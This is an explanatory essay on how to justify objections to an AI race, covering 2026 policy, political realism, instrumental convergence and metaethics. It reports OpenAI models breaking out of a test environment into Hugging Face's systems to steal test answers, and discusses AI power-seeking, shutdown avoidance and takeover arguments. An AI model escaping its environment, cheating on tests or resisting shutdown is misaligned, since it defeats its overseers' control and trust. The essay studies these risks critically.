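# How to Justify an Objection to Competitive AI Development

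## What an AI race is and what an objection to it must show

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states speed up the development of artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival will develop it first. Critics object that this leaves too little time to make the systems safe and exposes people to dangers they never agreed to. Defenders reply that somebody will build the technology anyway, and that it is better for a careful or democratic developer to build it first. Both sides tend to move quickly from facts about the competition to a judgment of it, but justifying an objection mostly requires explaining how the facts support the judgment.

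Two firms that sell rival chatbots compete, but they are in an AI race only if fear of the other makes each develop AI faster than it otherwise would. A racer is a company or state that takes part in an AI race. It holds back when it develops AI more slowly than it could so that safety work can keep up.

### The racers of 2026 and their critics

In late 2026 the leading racers are American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, all backed by their governments. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier (the most capable models of the moment) by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, accepts that figure but adds two months, because American companies often keep their best models in house for a while. According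 to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to race for other kinds of progress as well.

Some of the sharpest worry about an AI race comes from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading American labs published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Within days, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research itself, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country is under intense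 pressure not to slow down alone. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, if that becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. The blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as companies and a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that it was too mild. Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying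 civilisation or one above 90%, and that if they disagreed like that over a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

The US administration takes the opposite view on pace. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared the country to be "in a race to achieve global dominance" and promised to remove regulatory obstacles. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect officials' arguments for racing. Vice President Vance fears that if America pauses for safety, it could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Defense Secretary Hegseth argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, where a system's behavior doesn't fully match what people want of it. Because Hegseth admits the danger that critics point to but claims that moving too slowly is more dangerous, critics need to do more than repeat that AI is dangerous to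 answer him.

President Trump has played down the danger of AI. In September 2026 he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," as The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and he called the companies' warnings a hoax. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (his abbreviation for superintelligence). He also granted that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). At the same meeting, President Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

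The administration does accept some safeguards. Treasury Secretary Bessent said after the Shenzhen talks that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, although no written statement contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Six companies have also signed an accord on self-regulation with the White House. Officials met them on 3 December to set deadlines: the end of 2026 for each company to have an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern how the companies watch over their models, and none of the published deadlines limits how fast the companies may build them. The government's new Super Intelligence Force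 has the task of keeping America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

### Whether "race" is the right word

Arbel and Tokson think it is a mistake to call AI competition a race. The space race had a finish line on the Moon, but military and commercial AI will keep gaining capabilities without reaching a point at which anybody has won. A lasting victory would require the leader to disable its rival for good, by conquest, by destroying its capacity for AI research, or by threatening annihilation. Arbel and Tokson add that if officials have that in mind, they should tell the public. Qian found a similar problem in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China before any slowdown how big it would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Without one, nobody can ever show that the US is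 far enough ahead to slow down.

Their other main argument is that knowledge spreads to competitors. In 2017 Google published the design that modern language models are based on, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, but kept the method secret. The release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges this way through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer that speeds up may therefore speed up its competitors too.

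How much of a lead leaks away is partly a matter of measurement. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that American labs, with about sixteen times the computing power of Chinese labs, should be about 13 months ahead, and that distillation lets the Chinese labs recover about half of that gap. If those figures, which rest on scarce evidence, are right, leakage shortens a lead considerably but does not eliminate it. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-printing machines have lasted for decades. They attribute this to factories, capital and craft knowledge, which are harder to copy than software. But AI depends on chips made in such factories, and Arbel and Tokson accept that the United States might sustain a lead through chips and power generation.

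The hardest case for Arbel and Tokson is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The first developer to achieve this might turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close. They answer that technologies normally meet diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity will set limits, and that a pursuer would catch up once its own systems entered the same cycle. Their forecast is reasonable, but they make it conditional on self-improvement not bringing exponential returns. "Pacing the Frontier" treats a sudden acceleration as a real risk. Whether the race has anything like a finish line therefore depends on an open technical question.

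Even if Arbel and Tokson are right about all of it, people may still be racing, just as a bank run can begin at a sound bank if enough depositors fear that others will withdraw first. Arbel and Tokson come close to this point when they say that talk of a race can produce one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more, and both end up less secure, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson's evidence therefore concerns how much a racer stands to gain. It weakens the case for racing but does not show that there is no competition. It also constrains the critic, who cannot consistently argue both that the winner will rule the world and that there is nothing to win.

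### Naming the target

Someone who calls the AI race wrong may be objecting to the competitive situation as a whole, to the conduct of one racer, or to a policy that encourages racing. An argument that succeeds against one of these may not apply to the others.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, objects to the situation. In a comment that thezvi reprints, he describes a world "locked in a deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop alone, and concludes that the racers must coordinate to slow down. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if neither does. Gao could be right about the situation even if every company is doing the best thing open to it. Showing that OpenAI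 or Anthropic acts wrongly requires a further argument about what that company could do instead and what the drawbacks would be.

David Sacks, formerly the president's chief adviser on AI, made an argument about conduct while defending the administration's line. When Amodei called in September for a joint slowdown, Sacks replied that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This demanding standard makes each developer answerable for continuing work it believes is too dangerous, whatever its competitors do. But if Anthropic accepted the point and stopped, its competitors could carry on as before, leaving the situation that worries Gao in place with one fewer developer.

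Arbel and Tokson argue for a change in policy. They want the US government to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules, as it does for medicines and cars, and to stop treating deregulation as necessary to beat China. If the White House agreed, the labs would still compete, as Arbel and Tokson expect, and would lose only the extra pressure, or the excuse, that the government now provides. Their case against deregulation also does not apply to every policy that promotes racing. The Genesis Mission, which TRT World describes in *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*, is a programme to bring together American AI infrastructure for scientific research. The order that created it places the United States in a "decisive race", but a critic could refute the case for lighter regulation without undermining the programme.

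### An alternative and an addressee

A critic who calls racing wrong implies that someone should do something else, and must say what. One racer might hold back alone, as Sacks recommends to anyone who is worried. The racers might hold back together, which the signatories of the letter want to make possible. Or governments might forbid the work. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reported.

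These proposals depend on different facts. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk giving ground to less cautious rivals. Advocates of mutual restraint can accept this, but their argument then depends on each side being able to check that the others have slowed too. A ban also raises the question of who enforces it, and against whom. For states, the distinction between unilateral and mutual restraint is less sharp than it looks. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs waited an extra six months to release each new model, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance between them might hardly change. On that view, the United States could regulate without a treaty and keep most of its lead, though this depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American labs closely.

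The critic also needs to address somebody who can act on the objection. The lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws did all of this in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September. They objected to the labs' "rush" to build highly capable systems before solving the problems of alignment and safety, and asked the labs to set the pace of development together. Labs may find this difficult to do unaided. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, another signatory of the July letter, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust issues. A critic who made the same request of a government would be asking for permission, verification or law.

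### Prudential reasons, moral reasons and two kinds of realist

A reason that persuades one addressee may not persuade another, and reasons can be prudential or moral. A prudential reason appeals to the addressee's own interests. A moral reason appeals to what the addressee owes to others, or to the good and harm it does them, and it holds even when complying brings the addressee no advantage. Sacks gave the labs a prudential reason when he reminded them of their "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The state lawmakers gave an at least partly moral reason when they pointed to the essential systems on which everybody depends. One fact can support both kinds of reason, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the racers too. But if a government promised to cover the labs' liabilities, Sacks's reason would lose its force, while the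 moral reason would remain because the public would be in as much danger as before.

The word "realist" causes a similar confusion. Political realism is the view that states act, and on some versions should act, on interest and power, because no higher authority protects them. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. These views are independent. A diplomat may believe that states always act on interest and power and that it is objectively wrong of them to do so. A campaigner against AI races may doubt that there are any objective moral truths. So the advice to be realistic about China, even if it is sound, concerns how states behave or ought to behave, not whether moral claims can be true.

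Two moral theories offer critics different grounds for objecting to racing. Consequentialism is the view that the value of their outcomes makes acts or rules right or wrong. A consequentialist critic has to show that the likely results of racing are worse overall than those of the alternative. Contractualism, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, is the view that an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject principles permitting it. A contractualist asks what each person exposed to the risk could say against it on their own behalf, and does not simply add up different people's complaints.

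### Two developers

An invented example makes it easier to see what each kind of objection can deliver. Two developers, A and B, are working towards the same powerful AI system, and each can either race or hold back. A catastrophe, in this example, is an outcome in which AI kills everyone, and the world has 8 billion people. The chance of catastrophe depends on what the two of them choose:

| | B holds back | B races |
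|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2% | 8% |
| **A races** | 8% | 10% |

If both hold back, the technology and its benefits arrive five years later. All these numbers are hypothetical, and serve only to keep the arithmetic simple and the same from one argument to the next. No choice of figures would be neutral when experts disagree as widely as Soares describes. The table also leaves out what A and B stand to gain by being first, which is what makes racing tempting.

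The amount of added risk a critic can cite depends on what the objection targets. Mutual racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% under mutual restraint to 10%, so a critic of the overall situation can cite an increase of eight percentage points. A critic of A's conduct can cite only six points if B is holding back, or two if B is racing anyway. A government that pushes A into a race B has already joined can likewise argue that its policy adds only two points.

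## How describing power-seeking differs from endorsing it

The figures for A and B do not by themselves imply what either developer should do. If B is racing, A raises the chance of catastrophe from 8% to 10% by joining in, but somebody who did not care whether humanity survived could accept that fact and race anyway. The critic needs a further premise, for instance that nobody ought to add to the risk of killing everyone without a very good reason. Almost everybody accepts this premise, so critics seldom state it. Defenders of racing also leave premises unstated, and theirs are often harder to accept. Many of these defenders start from the claim that states always compete for power, that any capable agent will want it, or that evolution will leave the most powerful in control of the future.

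Power-seeking here means acquiring resources, influence or control because they help with almost any further aim. States, companies and AI systems may all do it. A writer who says it is widespread may approve of it, disapprove of it or have no opinion, and readers often guess wrong about which.

### Finding the missing premise

A careful reader of a text on power first looks for what the author claims as fact, and then for any conclusion about what is good or what somebody should do. If there is one, the reader works out which premise would connect it to the facts. This premise is itself evaluative, and authors often leave it unstated. The reader then tests it on cases where they have no stake in the answer.

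Xue and Guo's *AI Cold War with China?* quotes the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission makes the factual claim that China went from a "non-competitor" to a "near peer" in twenty years, and concludes that "we must win the AI competition". One premise that would connect the two is that a country should do whatever keeps it ahead of a rival that is catching up, but hardly anyone would apply that to a rival in cancer research. The commissioners must have had a narrower premise in mind, about what China would do with a lead in AI, and people can argue about that premise on its merits.

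David Hume noticed the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he complained that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case and then, without warning, switch to what ought to be. Philosophers usually take this as the logical point that purely factual premises do not entail a substantive conclusion about what anyone ought to do. An argument with only factual premises is therefore incomplete, but its conclusion may still be true, and somebody may be able to supply a good premise that completes it. Facts remain relevant, because once A accepts that it should not gamble with everyone's lives, the difference between 8% and 10% matters a great deal. Hume's gap also leaves open whether moral claims can be objectively true.

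In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued against defining goodness as a natural property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved. He called this the naturalistic fallacy. Someone who knows that a creature is more evolved can still sensibly ask whether it is better. If "better" meant "more evolved", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But Moore's test shows only that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still refer to the same thing. For example, a person can know that a glass contains water and sensibly ask whether it contains H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Anyone who claims that two such expressions refer to the same thing still has to argue for it.

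Both points also apply to critics. The argument "Companies race out of greed, so racing is wrong" is incomplete, because greedy people sometimes do useful things.

### Waltz, Mearsheimer and the conduct of states

Political realists supply the description of power that people cite most often in favour of racing. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the mid-twentieth century, traced the struggle for power to human nature, but he did not admire it. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, by Kenneth Waltz, quotes him blaming the desire for power for conflict and "concomitant evil". Waltz instead explained the struggle by the structure of the international system. In his model, states have "a single motive—the wish to survive", and since no higher authority protects them, they watch each other's strength and balance against whoever grows too strong.

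Waltz was explicit that his purpose was to explain. Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz*, quotes his definition of explaining, which includes saying "why patterns of behaviour recur", even when few or none of the actors like the results. When critics complained that he had left morality out, Waltz replied in 2004 that one might as well add a warning against falling from high buildings to a theory of gravity. Anyone who cites Waltz's theory in favour of an AI race therefore has to supply both the conclusion that racing is justified and the premise that connects the theory to that conclusion.

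Waltz did not always keep to his own rule. Craig shows that Waltz argued for decades that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to certain states would keep the peace, and that his last article was titled "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb". There he relied on the premise that nuclear war is a catastrophe worth preventing, which is a good premise but does not come from his theory. Craig does not dispute the premise, but he objects that there is little point in giving advice if the system produces war whatever anybody wants, as Waltz's early work implies.

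In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer sets out offensive realism, the theory that great powers try to gain as much power as they can. He presents it as an account of how states "should behave" as well as how they do, because it describes the best way to survive in a dangerous world. Craig counts him among the theorists whose method rules out normative judgments. If Craig is right, Mearsheimer breaks that rule at the start of his book. His bridge premise is that states should do what best secures their survival. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), he builds this premise into his definition of a rational state, which thinks intelligently about how to "maximize" its prospects of surviving. On that definition, "should" is prudential, and it leaves open how far a state may endanger other people in order to survive.

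Even if realism is treated only as advice about prudence, realists disagree about what states should do. According to Mearsheimer, Waltz thinks smart states settle for an "appropriate amount of power", because a state that seeks dominance provokes others into combining against it, as happened to Imperial Germany and Imperial Japan. Since great powers have so often ignored this, Mearsheimer concludes that Waltz's theory fails to explain their behavior and is most valuable as an account of how the world ought to work. Someone who accepts Waltz's version would consider it a mistake to pursue the "global dominance" in AI that the White House promised in 2025. An official who says that realism requires the United States to race has chosen Mearsheimer's version over Waltz's and should explain to the public why.

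### Why an AI system might want power

A similar claim about machines comes from people who are trying to prevent what they describe. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give an example in *Artificial Intelligence* of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems, but which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing.

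Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds the thesis into a six-step argument. By 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform people at tasks that confer it. People will have strong incentives to build them. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive. Some of the systems in use will seek power and do great damage, and this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control. The sixth step is that this loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The first five steps are forecasts, and the sixth adds an evaluation.

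Carlsmith also writes, "My aim is to investigate them." He put the chance that all six claims are true at about 5%, calling the estimate highly unstable, and raised it above 10% a year later. He wants to avoid disempowerment that systems beyond human control impose on people, but he does not assume that humans should always keep power. The thesis therefore does not justify racing. Power would be useful to A for almost any goal, but that does not entitle A to endanger B's customers, or anyone else, to get it.

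Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the forecast and argues that people conflate three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that power would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered. The argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but many statements of the instrumental convergence thesis amount to Goal Realization. Thorstad says that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

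Some researchers have tried to fill this gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose 2021 theorems Thorstad examines, model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward R in each, with later rewards discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1. They define the power an agent has in state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the value of the best course of action starting from s, and E averages over the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes any credit for already being in s, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the state with more futures has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. An agent that has shut down has only one future, so shutting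 down does badly. Suppose an agent can either shut down or settle permanently in one of nine other states, and values all ten differently. Shutting down is the best option in only one-tenth of the possible ways to assign those ten values to the states.

Thorstad has three replies. First, the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Second, the result depends on how one draws the model. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same theorem implies that most agents would choose to count sheep. Either adding such states is an easy fix, or counting options is a poor guide to what agents do. Third, the shuffled values need not be ones the agent could easily have had. Someone who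 likes helping an old lady across the road and hates the thought of robbing her could have those values swapped on paper, but that does not show that the helper nearly became a robber.

Thorstad is persuasive about the theorems but less so about present systems. As evidence that language models understand morality, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a system can answer such a question well and behave differently during a long task. The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for Goal Pursuit, though it is still far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

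Bales and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the goals future systems have, which may not be typical of all possible goals. They add that people might deliberately give a system power-seeking goals, in which case the thesis isn't needed to explain the danger. A critic of racing can safely say that advanced systems might seek power dangerously, but the evidence does not support saying that almost any intelligent system will.

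People sometimes make the reverse mistake, inferring that something will not happen because it is wrong. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström (2024) answers in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that this conflates facts and values, because a machine built to make paperclips may not share the values by which people judge the killing. Even if the machine recognised that the killing was wrong, that would not show that it cared.

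### Nietzsche's two uses of power

Friedrich Nietzsche is harder to classify, because he both describes the will to power and praises it. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he writes that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the results. This is a claim about what drives living things, and it contradicts the realists, who put survival first. In *The Antichrist*, written two years later, he makes power the standard of value by defining the good as whatever heightens the feeling of power in human beings.

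The philosopher Brian Leiter, who reads Nietzsche's will to power mainly as a psychological hypothesis, has examined the argument that might lead from describing power-seeking to endorsing it. It resembles John Stuart Mill's argument that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. If nothing can be good for people unless they are capable of desiring it, and all they ultimately desire is power, then only power can be good for them. The first premise has some plausibility, but the argument works only if the second holds without exception. Leiter doubts that it does, and doubts that Nietzsche consistently thought so, since Nietzsche also writes of people who lack the will to power. If people desire friendship or truth for their own sake, those can be good for them too.

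Even if the argument worked, it would show only what is good for the person who has power, not that they may endanger others to get it. Nietzsche was not cheering on governments either. He told the newly dominant Germans in *Twilight of the Idols* that power makes people stupid.

### Evolution and those who welcome a successor

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competing companies and armed forces will hand more and more work to whichever AI systems do it best, and will copy the successful ones. Systems that vary and compete in this way are subject to selection, which tends to reward selfishness towards other species. "Favors" in the title has its biological sense, as when selection favors bacteria that resist antibiotics, though it is easy to misread as approval. Hendrycks proposes ways to counteract the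 process, including careful design of AI systems' motivations, limits on their actions, and institutions that reward cooperation.

Other people tell a similar story and draw the opposite conclusion. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, describe life and civilisation as part of a physical tendency to capture and use more energy, and they want people to speed it up. Google co-founder Larry Page considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told an audience that AI could displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession".

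Moore's question applies to Page's remark. The next step can be a step down, because selection favors whatever reproduces well in its surroundings. Page and Sutton do have bridge premises, though. Jacobin also reports that Page has called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist", which implies that species membership has no moral weight of its own. Sutton told the magazine that intelligence and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". His premise is that these are what matter, whatever kind of body has them.

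That premise depends on the successors being conscious, and nobody knows whether they would be. It also treats a mind as replaceable by another of equal quality. A parent whose child had died would not accept that nothing was lost because a clever, conscious stranger had been born the same day. One can reject speciesism completely and still hold that killing existing people wrongs them, however impressive their successors are.

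Not every accelerationist argues from nature. Häggström uses the word for people such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who fear that excessive caution and regulation will delay or prevent the human flourishing that AI could bring. They are making a claim about harms and benefits, based on the ordinary premise that flourishing is good, so accusing Andreessen of the naturalistic fallacy would misread his argument.

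### Inevitability, survival and necessity

Three premises do most of the work when people move from "power-seeking happens" to "so we may race". Each contains some truth.

The argument from inevitability relies on the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If nothing can stop the AI race, nobody has a duty to stop it. But it does not follow that anyone may join in. Death is inevitable, for example, but nobody thinks this makes killing permissible. A competitor that cannot stop its rival can also still decide whether to add to the danger, and the two together can avoid most of it.

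Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares this with a remark by Robert Oppenheimer about scientific discovery. Altman's phrasing leaves out the people who build the technology. Many possible machines have never been built because nobody decided to pay for them.

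A defender can say more precisely that companies which hold back go out of business, so only racers remain. This may be true, and it would explain why we see so few companies holding back. It shows that holding back is costly, perhaps ruinous, but companies are still able to do it.

A state, like a person, must survive before it can pursue anything else. The premise about survival wrongly concludes from this that survival comes first, but something can be necessary for every other good without outweighing them all. People accept a small risk of death when they cross the street to buy bread, even though they must be alive to enjoy it. In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that the whole theory rests on a hidden assumption that national survival is an absolute goal, and he attributes this assumption to a neglect of economics. Economists expect people to give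 up a little of one good for enough of another, and governments trade some national security for other goods every time they pass a budget.

The word "survival" also changes meaning. A country can lose its lead in AI and still exist, or lose its independence and still have all its people. If survival means that people stay alive, the premise is a reason not to race, because A lowers humanity's chance of survival by racing, whatever B does. A's government may answer that it would accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to avoid living under B. Many people would sympathise, but the government would then be putting freedom ahead of survival, and it should defend that ranking openly.

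Necessity is a legal defense. Few of us would blame a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to escape a blizzard. She faces an immediate danger that she didn't create, has no reasonable alternative, and does less harm than she avoids. Racers have trouble meeting each of these conditions. Every racer helps create the pressure that it cites. The letter from lab employees describes an alternative, coordinated pacing, though no single company can bring it about. Nor can a racer cite the chance of catastrophe as the harm it avoids, because racing increases that chance. It has to name some other harm that racing prevents and show that this harm is large enough to outweigh the harm racing does.

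Pleas of necessity also blur the difference between justifying an act and excusing it. Justifying an act means saying it was right in the circumstances, while excusing it means admitting it was wrong but saying the person deserves less blame, or none. A developer who offers an excuse for racing has therefore conceded the critic's main point, that racing is wrong.

Häggström considers why the heads of AI companies race despite the danger, and suggests four explanations: the belief that somebody else will do it anyway, the belief that humanity is better off if their own company gets there first, macho confidence that they can handle it, and short-term commercial incentives. He admits that speculating about motives is risky, but adds that, whatever the motives, "an explanation for a behavior is not automatically an excuse for it." An explanation begins to excuse people when it shows that they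 did not know what they were doing or could not help it. Ignorance is a weak excuse here, as Häggström notes, because Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and Dario Amodei has put the risk at between 10% and 25%. Commercial incentives put pressure on people but do not force them to race. The belief that one's own company is the safest may justify racing if it is true, so a critic has to examine whether it is true and cannot dismiss it as psychology.

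### When a description changes what it describes

Waltz's comparison with gravity has a weakness. Theories of physics don't change how bodies fall, but officials read theories of international politics and articles about AI races, which may influence what they do. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the language of a race as a danger separate from that of an actual race. They feared, as Arbel and Tokson later did, that such talk could start a race, because governments that believe they are in a contest for supremacy may act more hastily and less openly.

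In 2023 Chatham House, a British think tank, warned that calling AI a race leaves "little breathing room" for people who question whether winning would be good, and might lead states to sidestep ethical rules when an advantage looked urgent. Later evidence supports this warning only in part. Chatham House's example was the indexes that rank countries by their readiness for AI. An index is a description, but many states have made climbing the rankings official policy. One well-known index used only ten indicators, and gave a country as much credit for having an AI strategy as for its rate of internet use. A government that publishes a strategy to climb such a table is responding to the description, whatever the state of its technology.

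Xue and Guo, citing another author, say that American investment in military AI partly motivates China's, and that both governments have published reports naming the other as a critical threat. They do not separate the effect of the reports from the effect of the investment, which Chinese planners would have noticed even without reading the reports. The evidence therefore makes it plausible that talk contributes to racing, but nobody has shown by how much.

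Suppose a journalist reports that B is racing. A false report may frighten A into racing, and B may then race in response. But if the report is true, A has learned something it needed to know. The words are the same in both cases, so the remedy cannot be to stop using them.

People who describe a race should therefore take care to be accurate. They should have evidence that fear of a rival is driving the work. They should attach conditions to their forecasts, because readers can act on "the companies will keep racing unless they can check on each other" but not on "the race is unstoppable." They should also report signs of restraint, such as Xi's call in November for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Where readers are likely to mistake a forecast for a recommendation, the author can add a sentence to prevent it, as Carlsmith did when he said what he was and was not assuming about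 human power.

The lab employees who signed the July letter had no duty to stay silent about the pressure on every company not to slow down alone, even though some readers may have taken their description as one more reason to hurry. Nobody can organise a joint slowdown without first saying why the companies do not slow down separately.

### Taking every description for advocacy

A critic who has learned that descriptions can do harm may start to treat all of them as propaganda. Häggström discusses the example of the philosopher Émile Torres, who argues that AI safety researchers and accelerationists descend from the same cluster of futurist movements, and concludes that even the safety researchers who now call for a slowdown can't be trusted. Torres expects them to join the race once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström grants that there are some signs of this, since the heads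 of leading labs have signed warnings about extinction and kept racing. Their conduct is evidence about them, but it is weak evidence about a researcher who describes power-seeking AI and has never built any. A shared intellectual ancestry is even weaker evidence.

Selective quotation makes the mistake easier. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, once said that he considered machines replacing humanity a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, even though these were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru cut the last fourteen words when they quoted him. Without those words, Hinton seems indifferent to bias and discrimination, when he was only ranking them below another danger.

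A critic can tell whether an author endorses power-seeking by looking for an evaluative conclusion in the text, and should not supply one if it is missing. Suspicion is reasonable when an author calls a rival country's power-seeking a menace but his own country's a law of nature, because that contrast is an evaluation even if he doesn't label it as one. Otherwise, the critic has a practical reason to be generous. An objection to the AI race needs to explain why companies and states find it so hard to stop, and many of the people who have worked on that question are realists, game theorists and forecasters who make no recommendations.

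## Whether the critic needs objective moral facts

A critic who recommends restraint can expect a racer to ask why her preference should bind him when he prefers to win. He might mean that no moral claim is really true, that the critic has no right to insist on hers, or that he has no reason to comply. These are separate complaints, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Which acts are wrong is a question for ethics. Philosophers still disagree about the main views in metaethics, so a critic should find out how much of her objection depends on them. Suppose she tells the head of developer A, "This race is wrong."

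### Five readings of "this race is wrong"

A moral realist takes the sentence to mean that this race is wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. The philosopher David Enoch defends an uncompromising version of realism, Robust Realism. He told Marshall, in *Shameless realism goes robust*, that people discover moral facts rather than create them, and that science doesn't study facts of this kind. Other realists think that wrongness is a natural property, much as water is H₂O. On either version, the critic can reply that the moral fact binds A even though her preference doesn't. She can mean everything she wanted to mean, but she has to explain how anybody knows such facts. This is especially hard for Enoch, who thinks they have no effects on anything.

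Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval, whereas realists take them to express beliefs about moral facts. For an expressivist, calling the race wrong amounts to saying "Down with this race, and with being comfortable about it!" The second half is included because moral attitudes, according to the expressivist Simon Blackburn, are also directed at other people's reactions. Expressivism seems to prevent the critic from saying that the race would be wrong even if nobody minded. Blackburn's quasi-realism is an attempt to make room for that claim. *On Standing One's Ground* (Sinclair 2014) quotes him as saying that our responses explain why we call cruelty wrong, but that the hideous things about cruelty are what make it wrong. A quasi-realist can likewise say that the danger to people makes the race wrong, and that it would still be wrong if everybody cheered.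 In saying so she condemns races that everybody cheers, which is an ordinary moral claim. In an argument with A she can say whatever a realist would say, but she has no independent moral fact to explain why she is right.

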